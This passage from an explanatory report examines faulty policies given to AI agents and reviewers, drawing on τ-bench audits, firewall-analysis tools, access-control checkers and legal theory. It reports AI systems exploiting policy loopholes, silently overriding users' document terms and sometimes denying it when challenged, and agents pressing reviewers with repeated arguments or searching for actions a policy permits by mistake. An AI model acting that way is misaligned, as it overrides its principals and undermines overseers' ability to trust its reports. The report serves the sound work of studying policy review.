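| Pass or fail | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Pass or fail, with an explanation | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Correction written by a person | 0.90 | 0.87 |

An agent that gets a failing grade learns that something went wrong, but not which clause caused it. An explanation such as "compensation should be offered regardless of modification intent" is close to the missing rule, but the system still has to turn it into a note and apply it to other customers.

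Choi and colleagues report that PolicyBank closes up to 82% of the gap between an uncorrected agent and one with the human-written correction:

(0.74 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 0.82

The figure is 0.48 / 0.87, or about 55%, by the stricter measure, which requires success in all four attempts. An airline that needs every customer treated alike would care more about this lower figure. Even with the human-corrected policy, the agent failed about one attempt in ten, so correcting the policy didn't remove the agent's own mistakes.

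The system also had some help in recognising these particular faults, because the instructions to the model that writes the notes list common types of policy fault that Choi and colleagues had drawn from the same benchmark. One example, insurance that should give customers flexibility but covers only specific reasons for cancelling, is nearly the same as the fault in nine of the 21 airline variants. A company whose policy has a different kind of fault might see smaller gains.

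A correction can also go too far. After one task, PolicyBank recorded that insurance covered reasons other than health and weather. The agent handled the variants correctly, but later it wrongly let a customer cancel who had chosen not to travel. Feedback on that mistake led PolicyBank to distinguish unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. The original policy would have handled such customers correctly, but the corrected agent got them wrong until a task happened to expose the problem.

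### Four treatments of the compensation clause

Choi and colleagues describe the reference answers as the developers' original intent. On that view, the airline wanted to compensate Muller, but its policy mistakenly tied compensation to a change of booking. Cao considers the reference answer one of two defensible readings. Under the more generous reading, the words about changing or cancelling describe what usually happens before an agent offers a certificate rather than setting a condition.

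Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (*SABER*, 2025) reached a third conclusion in the Amazon audit that Sierra later drew on. They judged that the policy was right and the answer key wrong, and removed the certificates. The research teams also disagree about other tasks.

| Reference answer | Choi and colleagues | Cuadron and colleagues | Cao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a customer who keeps a delayed flight | Right, and the policy is wrong | Wrong | One of two defensible readings |
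| Direct change from LaGuardia to JFK | Right, and the policy lacks an exception | Wrong, because the agent should cancel and rebook | One of two defensible readings |
| Identical replacement for a broken chair | Right, and the policy lacks an exception | Wrong, because the new item must differ | Not a loophole |

The generous reading of the compensation clause seems strained, since the clause mentions changing or cancelling twice, once as the customer's wish and once as something the agent has already done. Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, also adopted the strict reading when it removed the certificates from τ³-bench. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists 24 of the original airline test's 50 tasks as having known faults. Researchers there took a similar view of the certificates, and their 26-task version leaves out tasks whose answers contradict the policy, including those that issue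 certificates "without required preconditions". These judgements aren't fully independent, because Sierra used Amazon's audit and Princeton cites it.

None of this proves what the airline intended, because the airline is fictional and has no compensation manager to ask. The only evidence of intent in τ-bench is the policy document, the answer key that conflicts with it, and the maintainers' later change to the key.

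If the strict reading is right, PolicyBank taught its agents to issue certificates that they should have withheld. Nine of the 21 airline variants concern this clause. The experiment would still show that an agent can adopt a correction and apply it to new customers, but also that it does so when the correction is wrong. Choi and colleagues assumed a trusted developer and left the question of unreliable feedback for future work.

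The choice of standard also affects which tasks count as faulty. Choi and colleagues identified seven affected airline tasks out of 50, and so did Cao, but only three appear on both lists. For example, Choi and colleagues include a task in which the agent cancels insured flights for reasons unrelated to health or weather, but Cao excludes it because no reading of the policy supports cancelling them. The shared figure of 14% is not a reliable estimate of how often the policy is faulty, because the lists differ and the benchmark's developers wrote difficult requests on purpose.

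### Scores after correction

Correcting the airline tasks raised every model's measured success, sometimes substantially. The table combines results from Amazon and Anthropic, each of which prepared its own corrected version.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks | Corrections by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | Amazon |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | Amazon |
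| Qwen3 Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | Amazon |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | Anthropic |

The corrections also changed how the models compared. GPT-5 trailed Claude Sonnet 4 by six points on the original tasks and led it by almost seven on the corrected ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same before Anthropic's corrections and ten points apart after them. An organisation that chose a model using the original scores could have picked the less reliable one.

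Faulty policies account for only part of these changes. Cuadron and colleagues also found that the simulated customers' instructions were too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks. One customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and only one matches the answer key.

Anthropic observed Claude Opus 4.5 using two loopholes in the airline policy. It cancelled basic economy tickets and booked new ones, or upgraded customers and then changed their flights. Anthropic attributes this to empathy for customers in distress, such as one who had to rebook after a death in the family. The model stopped using the loopholes when the developers rewrote the policy to say that it was meant to prevent every way of changing a flight, which is fairly direct evidence that the wording caused the behaviour. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or measure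 how well they follow policies.

The same faults appear in other benchmarks. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports an audit of nine public benchmarks that test decisions based on written policies. In some cases, the scoring accepted incomplete answers or rejected answers that the policy supported. Checking one part of a benchmark against another didn't always reveal the error, because several parts could repeat it. The audit covered only selected cases, so it doesn't give an error rate for any whole benchmark.

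Newer models do well on the basic tasks. Sierra reports that text-based agents that reason before answering succeed on about 85% of them. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page describes using the airline test to compare the companies that host models, not the models' abilities. Harder policies still caused many failures in early 2026. In Sierra's new banking test, which spreads its rules over 698 documents, the best model reported, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of tasks. Even when agents received exactly the documents they needed, the best result was only 40%. More recent models may score higher.

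### What carries over to a separate reviewer

Cao, and separately Choi and colleagues, tested the agent that talks to the customer and takes the actions. Neither study included a separate reviewer, so their success rates do not measure a reviewer's reliability. An agent can fail by overlooking a request or choosing the wrong gift card, whereas a reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action complies with the policy.

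A reviewer would still face the problem of interpretation. If an agent proposed a $50 certificate for Muller, a reviewer with the same policy would have to choose between the same readings. A reviewer that read the policy literally would probably deny the certificate, and whether that was right would depend on what the airline intended.

The upgrade loophole could be harder for a reviewer to stop than for an agent to avoid. The agent first proposes to move a passenger from basic economy to economy on the same flights, which the policy allows for every reservation. It then proposes to change the passenger's flights, which the policy allows in economy. A reviewer that checks each action separately would approve both, even if the airline wanted to prevent the result. To stop this, the reviewer would need a record of the upgrade and a rule that made it relevant.

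The retail result suggests that fixed limits in the tools are a partial remedy, because they can prevent agents and reviewers from acting on different readings of the policy. The limits apply whether or not the reviewer understands the policy, but someone must first choose which reading to build into them.

It is less certain that PolicyBank's results apply to AI reviewers. A reviewer could keep similar notes, and it would probably learn more from explained corrections than from a list of its wrong verdicts. But in Choi and colleagues' test, the developer gave feedback after every task, whereas people rarely complain when a reviewer wrongly approves something.

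No published study appears to have given a separate reviewer a deliberately faulty policy and measured how often it enforced the errors. The closest is *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which found that AI judges' verdicts shifted strongly when researchers made the policy they applied stricter or more lenient. A reviewer that responds this way would also tend to follow a policy loosened by mistake.

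The judges also changed some verdicts, including some on clear cases, when the researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another, so a company can't assume that a judge that is stable under the benchmark's policy will be stable under the company's own policy.

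## Finding and repairing errors in a policy

A program can find some policy errors, called internal errors, by examining only the rules. At the refund desk, it can work out that rule 3 never applies, because rule 1 already permits every refund that rule 3 would deny. To find an external error, someone has to compare the rules with outside information, such as what their author meant, what the task needs or how people decided similar cases in the past. Rule 4 has an external error because it permits any account change, although its author meant it to cover only address changes.

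Repairing an internal error can also require information from outside the policy. The shop could fix the shadowed rule by moving rule 3 above rule 1 or by deleting rule 3. Moving it is right if the shop wants to stop refunds during a fraud review, but deleting it is right if the shop has since decided to trust its gold customers and forgot to remove the old rule.

### Searching every case with FIREMAN

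There are too many possible packets to test a firewall on each one, so Yuan, Mai and colleagues built *FIREMAN*, a program that works with whole sets of packets at once. It reads a rule list from the top and tracks three sets: the packets that earlier rules have accepted (A), the packets they have denied (D) and the packets that remain (R). For each rule, it compares the packets that the rule matches (P) with these sets.

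- If all of P lies in R, the rule decides only new cases, and FIREMAN classes it as good.
- If none of P lies in R, the rule never takes effect. FIREMAN reports shadowing if the earlier rules gave all those cases the opposite decision.
- If part of P lies in R, FIREMAN checks the rest for overlaps and may issue a warning.

Applied to the refund desk, the method gives these results.

| Rule | Cases that earlier rules have decided | Result |
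|---|---|---|
| 1. Permit refunds to gold customers | None | Good |
| 2. Deny refunds on old orders | Gold customers' old orders, permitted | Warning |
| 3. Deny refunds to gold customers under fraud review | All of them, permitted | Error |
| 4. Permit account changes requested by staff | None | Good |

Rule 4 passes because no other rule mentions account changes. An over-broad rule will always pass this kind of check if no other rule covers its subject.

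FIREMAN stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no tests on a packet. The tests for a network address check its binary digits. One block of addresses in the paper begins with 10000000 and another with 11000000. The diagram for either block tests all eight digits, but the diagram for both blocks together skips the second, since either value matches. A small diagram can describe an enormous number of packets, and a computer can quickly find where two diagrams overlap.

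Because FIREMAN compares each rule with the accumulated sets, it goes through a simple list only once. It checked an 800-rule list in under three seconds. It also catches rules that several earlier rules jointly shadow.

The same sets can describe a network with several firewalls. Two firewalls in a row accept only the traffic that both accept, A₁ ∩ A₂. If traffic can take either of two routes, the network accepts whatever at least one route accepts, A₁ ∪ A₂. FIREMAN reports an inconsistency if one route blocks traffic that another lets through. A shop would have the same problem if its chat reviewer refused a refund that its email reviewer would approve.

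Yuan and colleagues tried FIREMAN on three firewall configurations, two of them in active use.

| Configuration | Rules | Policy violations | Inconsistencies | Inefficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company network | 249 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| Campus network | 94 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Another company network | 36 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

All 16 inconsistencies came from nine rules on one list, which allowed certain diagnostic messages to four machines and blocked others to the surrounding networks. Yuan and colleagues think the administrator probably wrote these rules that way on purpose. The seven inefficiencies were redundant rules, which change no decisions. So the search within the rules probably found no wrong firewall decisions.

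The eight policy violations came from comparing the rules with outside information. FIREMAN had a list of traffic that most networks should block, compiled from Wool's common errors and a public register of unused addresses. The campus firewall's administrator had also left a comment about wanting to deny all unroutable packets, meaning those with addresses nobody could legitimately be using. The rules blocked three ranges of such addresses but let in others. The comment makes this good evidence of a policy error rather than only a departure from a guideline.

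Yuan and colleagues prove that FIREMAN finds every misconfiguration and raises no false alarms, but only under their own definitions of misconfiguration. They acknowledge an "intention gap", since the program cannot distinguish a deliberate exception from a mistake, and leave such cases to the administrator, "who surely knows his/her own intention". Interviews by Bauer and colleagues suggest that this assumption is too optimistic, because the person who edits the rules often isn't the person who decides the policy.

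### Choosing an order with FAME

An administrator who learns only that two rules conflict doesn't know which cases are affected or which other rules are involved. Hu, Ahn and Kulkarni (2010), in *FAME*, criticise FIREMAN for leaving out this information and for comparing each rule only with the rules before it. Their program divides all possible cases into non-overlapping segments. Every case in a segment matches exactly the same rules. At the refund desk, the four rules produce six segments, five of which concern refunds.

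| Refund | Matching rules | Current decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gold customer in good standing, recent order | 1 | permit |
| Gold customer in good standing, old order | 1 and 2 | permit |
| Gold customer under fraud review, recent order | 1 and 3 | permit |
| Gold customer under fraud review, old order | 1, 2 and 3 | permit |
| Ordinary customer, old order | 2 | deny |

The sixth segment contains account changes requested by staff, which match only rule 4. The three segments that match more than one rule contain conflicts, and FAME needs a preferred decision for each. Suppose the shop wants to exempt gold customers from the time limit but refuse anyone under fraud review. FAME would then search for a rule order that permits the second row and denies the third and fourth. The order 3, 1, 2 does this.

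The full version of FAME chooses some of the preferred decisions automatically. It scores the risk of each conflicting segment from 0 to 10, based on the value and known weaknesses of the machines that the traffic could reach. In the experiments, a score above 8 meant deny and a score below 2 meant allow. For scores in between, an administrator picks a principle, such as giving priority to the newest rule or the one written by the most senior person.

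Finding the best order can be difficult. The largest group of linked conflicts in the tests has 18 rules, which can be ordered in more than six quadrillion ways. FAME tries every order for small groups and uses a faster, approximate search for larger ones. Sometimes no order gives the preferred decision in every segment.

Hu and colleagues found that the reordered lists gave the preferred decision in 92% of conflicts on average, compared with 63% for the original lists. By their own measure, this reduced security risk by 45%. The result shows that FAME can usually carry out a set of choices, but not whether those choices were right. A risk score for the refund desk might reflect how much money a fraudster could take, but it wouldn't show whether the shop had promised gold customers refunds on old orders.

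Reordering also can't repair rule 4. It would permit the bank-account change from any position in the list.

### Learning from past decisions

Records of what people do can suggest what a policy should allow. *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems* (Bauer, Garriss and Reiter, 2008) looked for patterns in records from an access-control system in use. For example, if most people who enter two laboratories also enter a nearby storeroom, someone who uses both laboratories but can't open the storeroom may be missing a permission. The method correctly predicted 58% of the intended policy, though an administrator still had to approve each change.

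This approach is better suited to finding missing permissions than excessive ones. If staff have asked the refund agent for hundreds of new delivery addresses and never for a new bank account, that could mean rule 4 is too broad, or only that customers change banks less often than they move house. Past decisions can also contain the mistake the shop is looking for. After a year of following rule 1, the records would show the shop regularly paying gold customers who were under fraud review.

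A refused request gives a more specific clue, because someone has just complained that the rules are too narrow. Multiview, a tool built by Shen, Shan and Zhou, shows an administrator different changes that would allow a refused request. In a study with 20 participants, people made fewer insecure fixes with the tool. For the customer with the broken kettle, such a tool might offer both "Permit any refund" and a rule that permits refunds only for ordinary customers with recent orders. The manager would still have to choose the time limit.

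### Comparing rules with their source sentences

An organisation that turns a prose policy into formal rules can check the rules against the prose. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, measured how well this works. Their system turned 714 sentences from public software requirements into 1,148 rules for hospital records, course registration and conference management. They checked the rules by back-translation, in which a program wrote each rule as an English sentence and a language model judged whether the source sentence stated it. The model also saw the two preceding sentences so it could tell whom a word like "he" referred to.

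The researchers first tested the method on 650 errors they had deliberately inserted into a set of rules, including 120 inserted for an earlier study.

| Inserted error | Share found | Number inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Permission recorded as a prohibition, or the reverse | 100% | 120 |
| Incorrect response to an event | 100% | 50 |
| Unrelated resource | 98.3% | 120 |
| Incorrect person or role | 95.0% | 120 |
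| Broader resource than the sentence names | 90.8% | 120 |
| Incorrect action | 86.7% | 120 |
| All inserted errors | 94.6% | 650 |

The outside comparison adds a lot when the error is that a rule names too broad a resource. An earlier program that examined only the structure of the rules found 11 of those 120 errors, or 9.2%. A rule that gives access to a patient's whole record is well formed even when the sentence allows access only to an identification number.

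Habib and colleagues then looked for errors that their system had made by itself. They had marked 31 of the 714 sentences as wrongly translated. They ran the check with two language models, each combined with five simple tests that needed no model.

| Model | Inserted errors found | Sentences sent to a person | Real errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.6% | 75 (10.5%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |
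| gpt-oss-20b | 85.1% | 73 (10.2%) | 24 of 31 (77%) |

Inserted errors were easier to find than real ones, partly because of how the researchers made them. For most of the new kinds of error, they replaced a name with one that shared no word with the original and didn't appear in the source sentence. A rule about librarians, for example, is an obvious mismatch for a sentence about doctors. The five real errors that Qwen3.8-27B missed were all well-formed rules close to the wording of the source. Three of them left out a condition, such as a restriction on when a permission applied.

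In the most common real error, which accounted for 18 of the 31 cases, the system recorded a permission or duty only as a fact about what belongs to what, which also left the model with nothing to judge. Given "The doctor is presented with a list of appointments", it might record that the list belongs to the system but leave out the doctor's permission to see it. The simple tests looked for this pattern, for instance by searching for phrases like "is presented with", and the full check found 17 of the 18 errors. Without these tests, the model would have missed many more real errors. The same tests might help much less in documents where other mistakes are common.

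Qwen3.8-27B's check selected 75 sentences, a tenth of the total, which leaves a person far less to reread. Of these, 26 contained errors, 24 had minor problems and 25 were correct. The researchers identified the 31 errors themselves, in a single pass with help from a language model, so they and the check may have missed some of the same errors.

A program can misapply a correctly translated policy if it doesn't support every part of it. The NIST software that Habib and colleagues used for enforcement can't check conditions. With an ordinary export, 98 of 715 permissions would have applied whether or not their conditions were met, including permissions that should have ended when course registration closed. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that leaves those permissions out, with another program checking the conditions.

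People had made similar mistakes in the answer key. For 18 of the 714 sentences, the answer key's rule named a broader resource than the sentence did. One sentence let patients view their upcoming appointments, but the rule covered past appointments too.

This check would pass rule 4 because, like any back-translation, it compares the rule only with the prose. Disagreement among models can help locate vague passages, but "any account change" isn't vague.

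### Showing the author what a rule permits

The woman who wrote rule 4 might recognise the mistake if the shop showed her a list of what the rule allows. She may not think of bank accounts when she reads "any account change", but she would if the list included "change the bank account that receives refunds". The list has to be accurate, though, and a language model may summarise the rule incorrectly.

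Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked language models to explain 587 Amazon cloud policies and tested their understanding in two ways. For each policy, a model had to predict which of 20 requests would be allowed (half were). It also had to rebuild the policy from its own explanation, and a program checked whether the rebuilt policy allowed the same requests as the original.

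| Test of reasoning models | Range of results |
|---|---|
| Similarity between explanations of the original and rebuilt policies | 90.7–96.0% |
| Rebuilt policies equivalent to the original | 36.0–93.7% |
| Correct predictions about requests | 59.1–67.9% |

Guessing would get about half the predictions right. The explanations stayed consistent even when the decisions changed, so a clear and confident summary is weak evidence that a policy does what it appears to do. The models were from 2025, including Grok 3, and newer ones may do better. An organisation would still need a way to tell which summaries to trust.

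Vatsa and colleagues built PolicySummarizer to provide one. It first works out an exact description of the files or other resources that a policy makes accessible. This description is correct but often unreadable. In one example, a musician's policy made certain songs and lyrics public, and the exact description ran to over 4,000 characters. A language model then shortens it, and a program measures how closely the short version S matches the exact version E:

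J(E, S) = |E ∩ S| / |E ∪ S|

The score is the number of resources that both versions include, divided by the number that at least one includes. A score of 1 means that the versions match for all resource names up to a chosen maximum length. If the score falls below a threshold set by the user, PolicySummarizer shows the exact version instead. The short version of the musician's policy scored 1 and fitted on one line.

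The average score across 746 policies from three cloud providers was 0.93, but 27 of the 546 Amazon summaries had no meaningful overlap with the exact description. A summary can also score high and still omit what matters most. If rule 4 permits ten types of account change, a summary that lists nine of them scores 0.9, even if the missing type is the bank account. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring a score of 1 for important reviews.

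They also tested the tool on 41 people, including graduate students and software engineers. Participants first answered questions from the policy code alone, then answered the same questions with the tool.

| Task | Correct from code | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy makes accessible | 61% | 100% |
| Name an accessible resource outside the expected folder | 71% | 85% |
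| Say what a revised policy newly allows | 44% | 95% |
| Say what a revised policy no longer allows | 39% | 93% |

In the last two tasks, the revised policy looked different but produced exactly the same decisions, and most people reading the code reported changes that didn't exist. Participants always used the tool second, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone couldn't explain the gains on three of the four tasks. The second task's gain was small enough to be due to chance.

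The study shows that people can understand a policy's effects more accurately with help. The participants hadn't written the policies, so the study didn't test whether policy writers notice permissions they never meant to grant.

### Revising rules after failures

Other systems revise the rules only after a wrong decision. PolicyBank did this with written notes, which a language model had to interpret each time. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses formal rules instead, so a program can check each revision before it takes effect.

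VEPA describes every action by an AI agent with a fixed set of fields, such as the type of action, the data involved and the recipient. After each batch of decisions, it receives feedback on which actions it should have allowed or refused. A language model then proposes changes to the rules. It can add, delete or rewrite a rule, split one into two, or merge two into one. A program checks each proposal for conflicts and for regressions, which are cases that the old rules decided correctly but the new rules would get wrong.

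VEPA treats these two problems differently. It rejects any policy in which two rules with opposite decisions could apply to the same action. It would reject the refund desk's original list, because rule 1 overlaps with rules 2 and 3. VEPA could remove the conflict with rule 3 by narrowing rule 1 to "Permit any refund to a gold customer who is not under fraud review". To remove the conflict with rule 2, it would also have to decide whether gold customers can get refunds on old orders, and the conflict check would accept either answer.

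Regressions are allowed, but VEPA tries to limit them. For each candidate policy π, it calculates how well the policy repairs known failures (M_F) and how much it damages correct decisions (M_R), both on a scale from 0 to 1. It then picks the candidate with the highest value of

min(M_F, 1 − M_R)

Suppose these scores are simple shares, and the shop has records of 20 failures and 1,000 correct decisions. One candidate repairs 18 failures but breaks 200 correct decisions, so its value is min(0.90, 0.80) = 0.80. Another repairs 15 failures and breaks only five correct decisions, so its value is min(0.75, 0.995) = 0.75. The formula ranks the first candidate higher, although it causes many more errors than it fixes. A shop might prefer to count errors, or to weigh them by cost.

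A further check makes such an outcome less likely. A rule takes effect only after enough past cases support it. VEPA estimates the rule's error rate q from s cases that agree with the rule and c cases that contradict it:

q ~ Beta(α₀ + c, β₀ + s)

This is a probability distribution over possible error rates, where α₀ and β₀ represent the starting assumption. VEPA takes a value from the upper end of the distribution and activates the rule only if that value is low enough. For example, if the shop starts by assuming every error rate is equally likely and wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, a rule needs 58 supporting cases and none against it. If the refund desk handles two gold customers under fraud review each day, a corrected fraud rule would take 29 days to activate, while a rule about bank-account changes might take years. The check protects the shop from hasty revisions,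 but it takes longest for rare actions, and some of those could be the most harmful.

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on three collections of safe and unsafe agent behaviour. They measured results with the F1 score, averaged over allowed and refused actions. The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

| Test | VEPA | Best competing system |
|---|---|---|
| Safety collection, actions covered by VEPA's rules | 0.81 | 0.79 |
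| Agent-tool collection, actions covered by VEPA's rules | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| All three collections mixed | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Mixed, with a tenth of the feedback reversed at random | 0.81 | 0.77 |

By the end, VEPA's active rules covered 80% to 89% of new actions in each collection. In a separate test, a language model decided the remaining actions, and the combined system still did better than its competitors. Removing the program that checked revisions for conflicts and malformed rules lowered the F1 score by 0.13, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03. This suggests that the program's checks contribute much of the benefit.

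VEPA's guarantees apply only after a language model has filled in the fields that describe an action. If the model records a bank-account change as an address change, the rules will give the decision for an address change. VEPA also relies on the feedback it receives. Correct labels tend to outnumber random mistakes, but a manager who misunderstands the refund policy may give the same wrong answer every time, and those answers would count as consistent evidence for a wrong rule. ActGov, another system from 2026 that revises rules after failures, has administrators confirm its changes, which helps if they know what the organisation wants.

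### What a solver can prove

Many of these tools depend on a solver, a program that searches for a case that meets a set of logical conditions. To check whether the refund desk ever pays a customer under fraud review, someone could ask a solver for an action x such that

Refund(x) ∧ FraudReview(x) ∧ Permitted(x)

For the original rules, the solver would return a gold customer under fraud review. If the shop moved rule 3 to the top, the solver would find no such case. That result covers every possible refund, including combinations nobody has thought of, provided the formulas describe the rules correctly. Solvers can also run out of time. When Vatsa and colleagues compared 546 pairs of policies, 26 comparisons didn't finish.

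Someone has to choose which property the solver tries to prove. The shop could ask whether staff can get a customer's bank account changed, and the solver would immediately find that rule 4 allows it. But a manager who thought to ask that question would probably have already noticed the problem with rule 4. The solver also can't determine whether the result is a mistake, since some shops may want staff to make such changes.

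A solver can find the effects of a repair without anyone choosing a property in advance. It compares the old policy P₁ with the new policy P₂ by looking for cases in two sets:

- P₂ ∧ ¬P₁, the actions that only the new policy permits;
- P₁ ∧ ¬P₂, the actions that only the old policy permits.

If the shop moved rule 3 to the top, the first set would be empty and the second would contain only refunds to gold customers under fraud review. If the manager instead added "Permit any refund" to help the customer with the broken kettle, the first set would contain every refund to an ordinary customer, including those on orders from years ago. A manager who saw that list before saving the rule could add a time limit.

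## Whether a reviewer should question the policy

Searches and audits miss some faults in a policy, so a reviewer will sometimes find one while an action is waiting for approval. Suppose the refund desk's agent again proposes a $400 refund to a gold customer under fraud review. Rule 1 permits the refund, but the reviewer can see from rule 3 that the shop wanted to stop such refunds. The reviewer could respond in four ways.

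| Response | The refund | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule silently | The agent pays it | Nothing |
| Apply the rule and flag it | The agent pays it | Rule 1 shadows rule 3 |
| Hold the action and ask | It waits for a manager's decision | The same, before any money moves |
| Override the rule | The reviewer refuses it | Nothing, unless the reviewer reports what it did |

A literal reviewer applies the rule without comment. If the reviewer also flags the rule, the verdict is the same, but the shop has a chance to correct the rule before more cases arrive. If two such customers come in each day and a manager takes five days to act on the flag, the shop still pays ten improper refunds, totaling $4,000.

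Silent overriding is the hardest response to detect. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) measured how often language models do something similar when they draft business documents. It gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful requests, such as writing up payment terms the user had already negotiated. The models could suggest changes separately, but they were not supposed to change the substance without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 made such unannounced changes in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined.

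AlShikh then challenged 65 of the Claude overrides. In about three quarters, the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgement, but in a fifth it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. Drafting is a different task from reviewing, so these rates may not apply to reviewers, but they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on a reviewer to report its own departures from the policy. If the rules are formal, an ordinary program can apply them to the same actions and list every verdict that differs from the reviewer's.

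### Rules that cover too much or too little

Legal philosophers have long argued about when someone applying a rule should look beyond its words. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but its words don't settle whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra, and argued that judges need more than the rule's words to decide cases in the penumbra.

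Lon Fuller replied the same year that a rule's purpose matters even when its words seem plain. He asked what Hart would do if local patriots wanted to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but the memorial might not threaten anything the rule was meant to protect.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer explains why such cases are unavoidable. A rule is a generalisation, so it will apply in some cases where its purpose doesn't, and fail to apply in some where its purpose does. The effect of each kind of mismatch depends on whether the rule permits or denies something.

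| | Covers too much | Covers too little |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Rule 4 lets staff change a customer's bank account | Rule 1 refunds only gold customers, so an ordinary customer can't return a broken kettle |
| Deny | Rule 2 refuses a refund on a 100-day-old heater that its maker has recalled | Rule 3 mentions refunds but not bank-account changes during a fraud review |

Schauer argues that someone who departs from a rule whenever it fails to serve its purpose isn't really following the rule, because they would make the same decisions if they knew only the purpose. A rule makes a difference only if people sometimes follow it when it gives a worse result. Schauer thinks this can be worthwhile, for example when the rule's author has good reason not to trust the judgement of the people who apply it. Schauer also accepts that people can override a rule when the stakes are high enough.

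Hart's distinction is useful for AI reviewers because the four responses mostly concern plain cases. If a handbook allows refunds "within a reasonable time", a reviewer has to interpret that phrase before applying the rule. Rule 4 needs no interpretation, since a bank-account change is plainly an account change. To refuse such a change, the reviewer would have to depart from the rule's words.

### The case for literal review

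If a reviewer applies rules literally, staff can predict the effects of a new rule by testing it on past requests. The reviewer's mistakes will also be consistent. A manager who finds one improper refund under rule 1 can search the records for other gold customers under fraud review, because the reviewer will have refunded all of them. If a reviewer uses its own judgement, its mistakes may follow no pattern that a database search could find.

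This predictability depends on how well people understand their own rules. Most of the Windows users who tried to give Jana access to a file got it wrong, even though Windows applied its method consistently. With prose policies, two literal reviewers may also read the same sentence differently.

Literal review also makes it clear who is responsible. If the shop loses $400 under rule 1, the rule is at fault and its owner can correct it. If the reviewer often departs from the rules, the shop must first find out whether the loss came from a rule or from the reviewer's judgement. Recording a reason for each override makes this easier, but the shop would still have given an AI system part of a job it had assigned to a manager.

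A third advantage is that an agent can't argue with a literal reviewer about what a rule is for. After a refusal, an agent might add that the customer has had a death in the family or that the shop surely never meant the rule for someone like her. Suppose a reviewer that considers purposes wrongly accepts 2% of such arguments. If an agent makes 50 of them, and the reviewer judges each one independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

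1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

A literal reviewer would refuse all 50. But a persistent agent can stop arguing and look for an action that the policy permits by mistake, which the reviewer would approve.

### Treating the written rule as evidence

People who favour reading rules by their purpose point out that rule writers can't foresee every case. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops a mathematical version of this idea for robots that follow a reward function, a formula that scores possible behaviour. The paper proposes that a robot should treat the formula as evidence of what its designer wants instead of as a complete definition.

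In their example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so her formula doesn't penalise lava. A robot that takes the formula literally may drive through lava to save time. But a formula that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on all the maps Alice considered, so her choice of formula is no evidence that she considers lava safe.

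The researchers express this as a probability:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here w\* is the set of weights for what Alice really wants, w̃ is the set she wrote down, and M̃ is the setting she had in mind. φ(ξ) measures features, such as the number of steps on grass, of the route ξ that a robot following w̃ would take in that setting. β represents how good Alice is at writing formulas. The equation means that Alice is more likely to write a formula if the behaviour it produces would satisfy her in the setting she imagined.

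The robot works backwards from the written formula to the intentions that could lie behind it. It then samples some of these intentions and chooses a route that does well even under the one where it scores lowest. Since some of these intentions penalise lava, the robot goes around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps, with no lava in the designer's maps and 5% lava in the test maps. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the formula literally. The method also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. All the robots did worse when a program first sorted the terrain into familiar types, because the program could mistake lava for the target.

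The same reasoning applies to rule 4. Its author was thinking of addresses, and for addresses, "any account change" leads to the same decisions as "any change of address". The rule is therefore only weak evidence that she wanted staff to be able to change bank accounts. It is still some evidence, because an author who wanted to permit only address changes would probably have written "address". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly compare their method to the way people interpret speech. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

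A reviewer using this method would need to know which cases the author had considered, and policies rarely include that information. The shop could supply it by recording a purpose and a few examples with each rule. When Anthropic's developers added a purpose to the airline policy in τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using loopholes to change flights.

A reviewer can also be too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as "a giant pot of gold". Similarly, a reviewer that refused every account change the policy's author hadn't thought of would refuse new phone numbers along with new bank accounts. The researchers expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions, which for a reviewer corresponds to holding an action and asking.

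### When obedience does better

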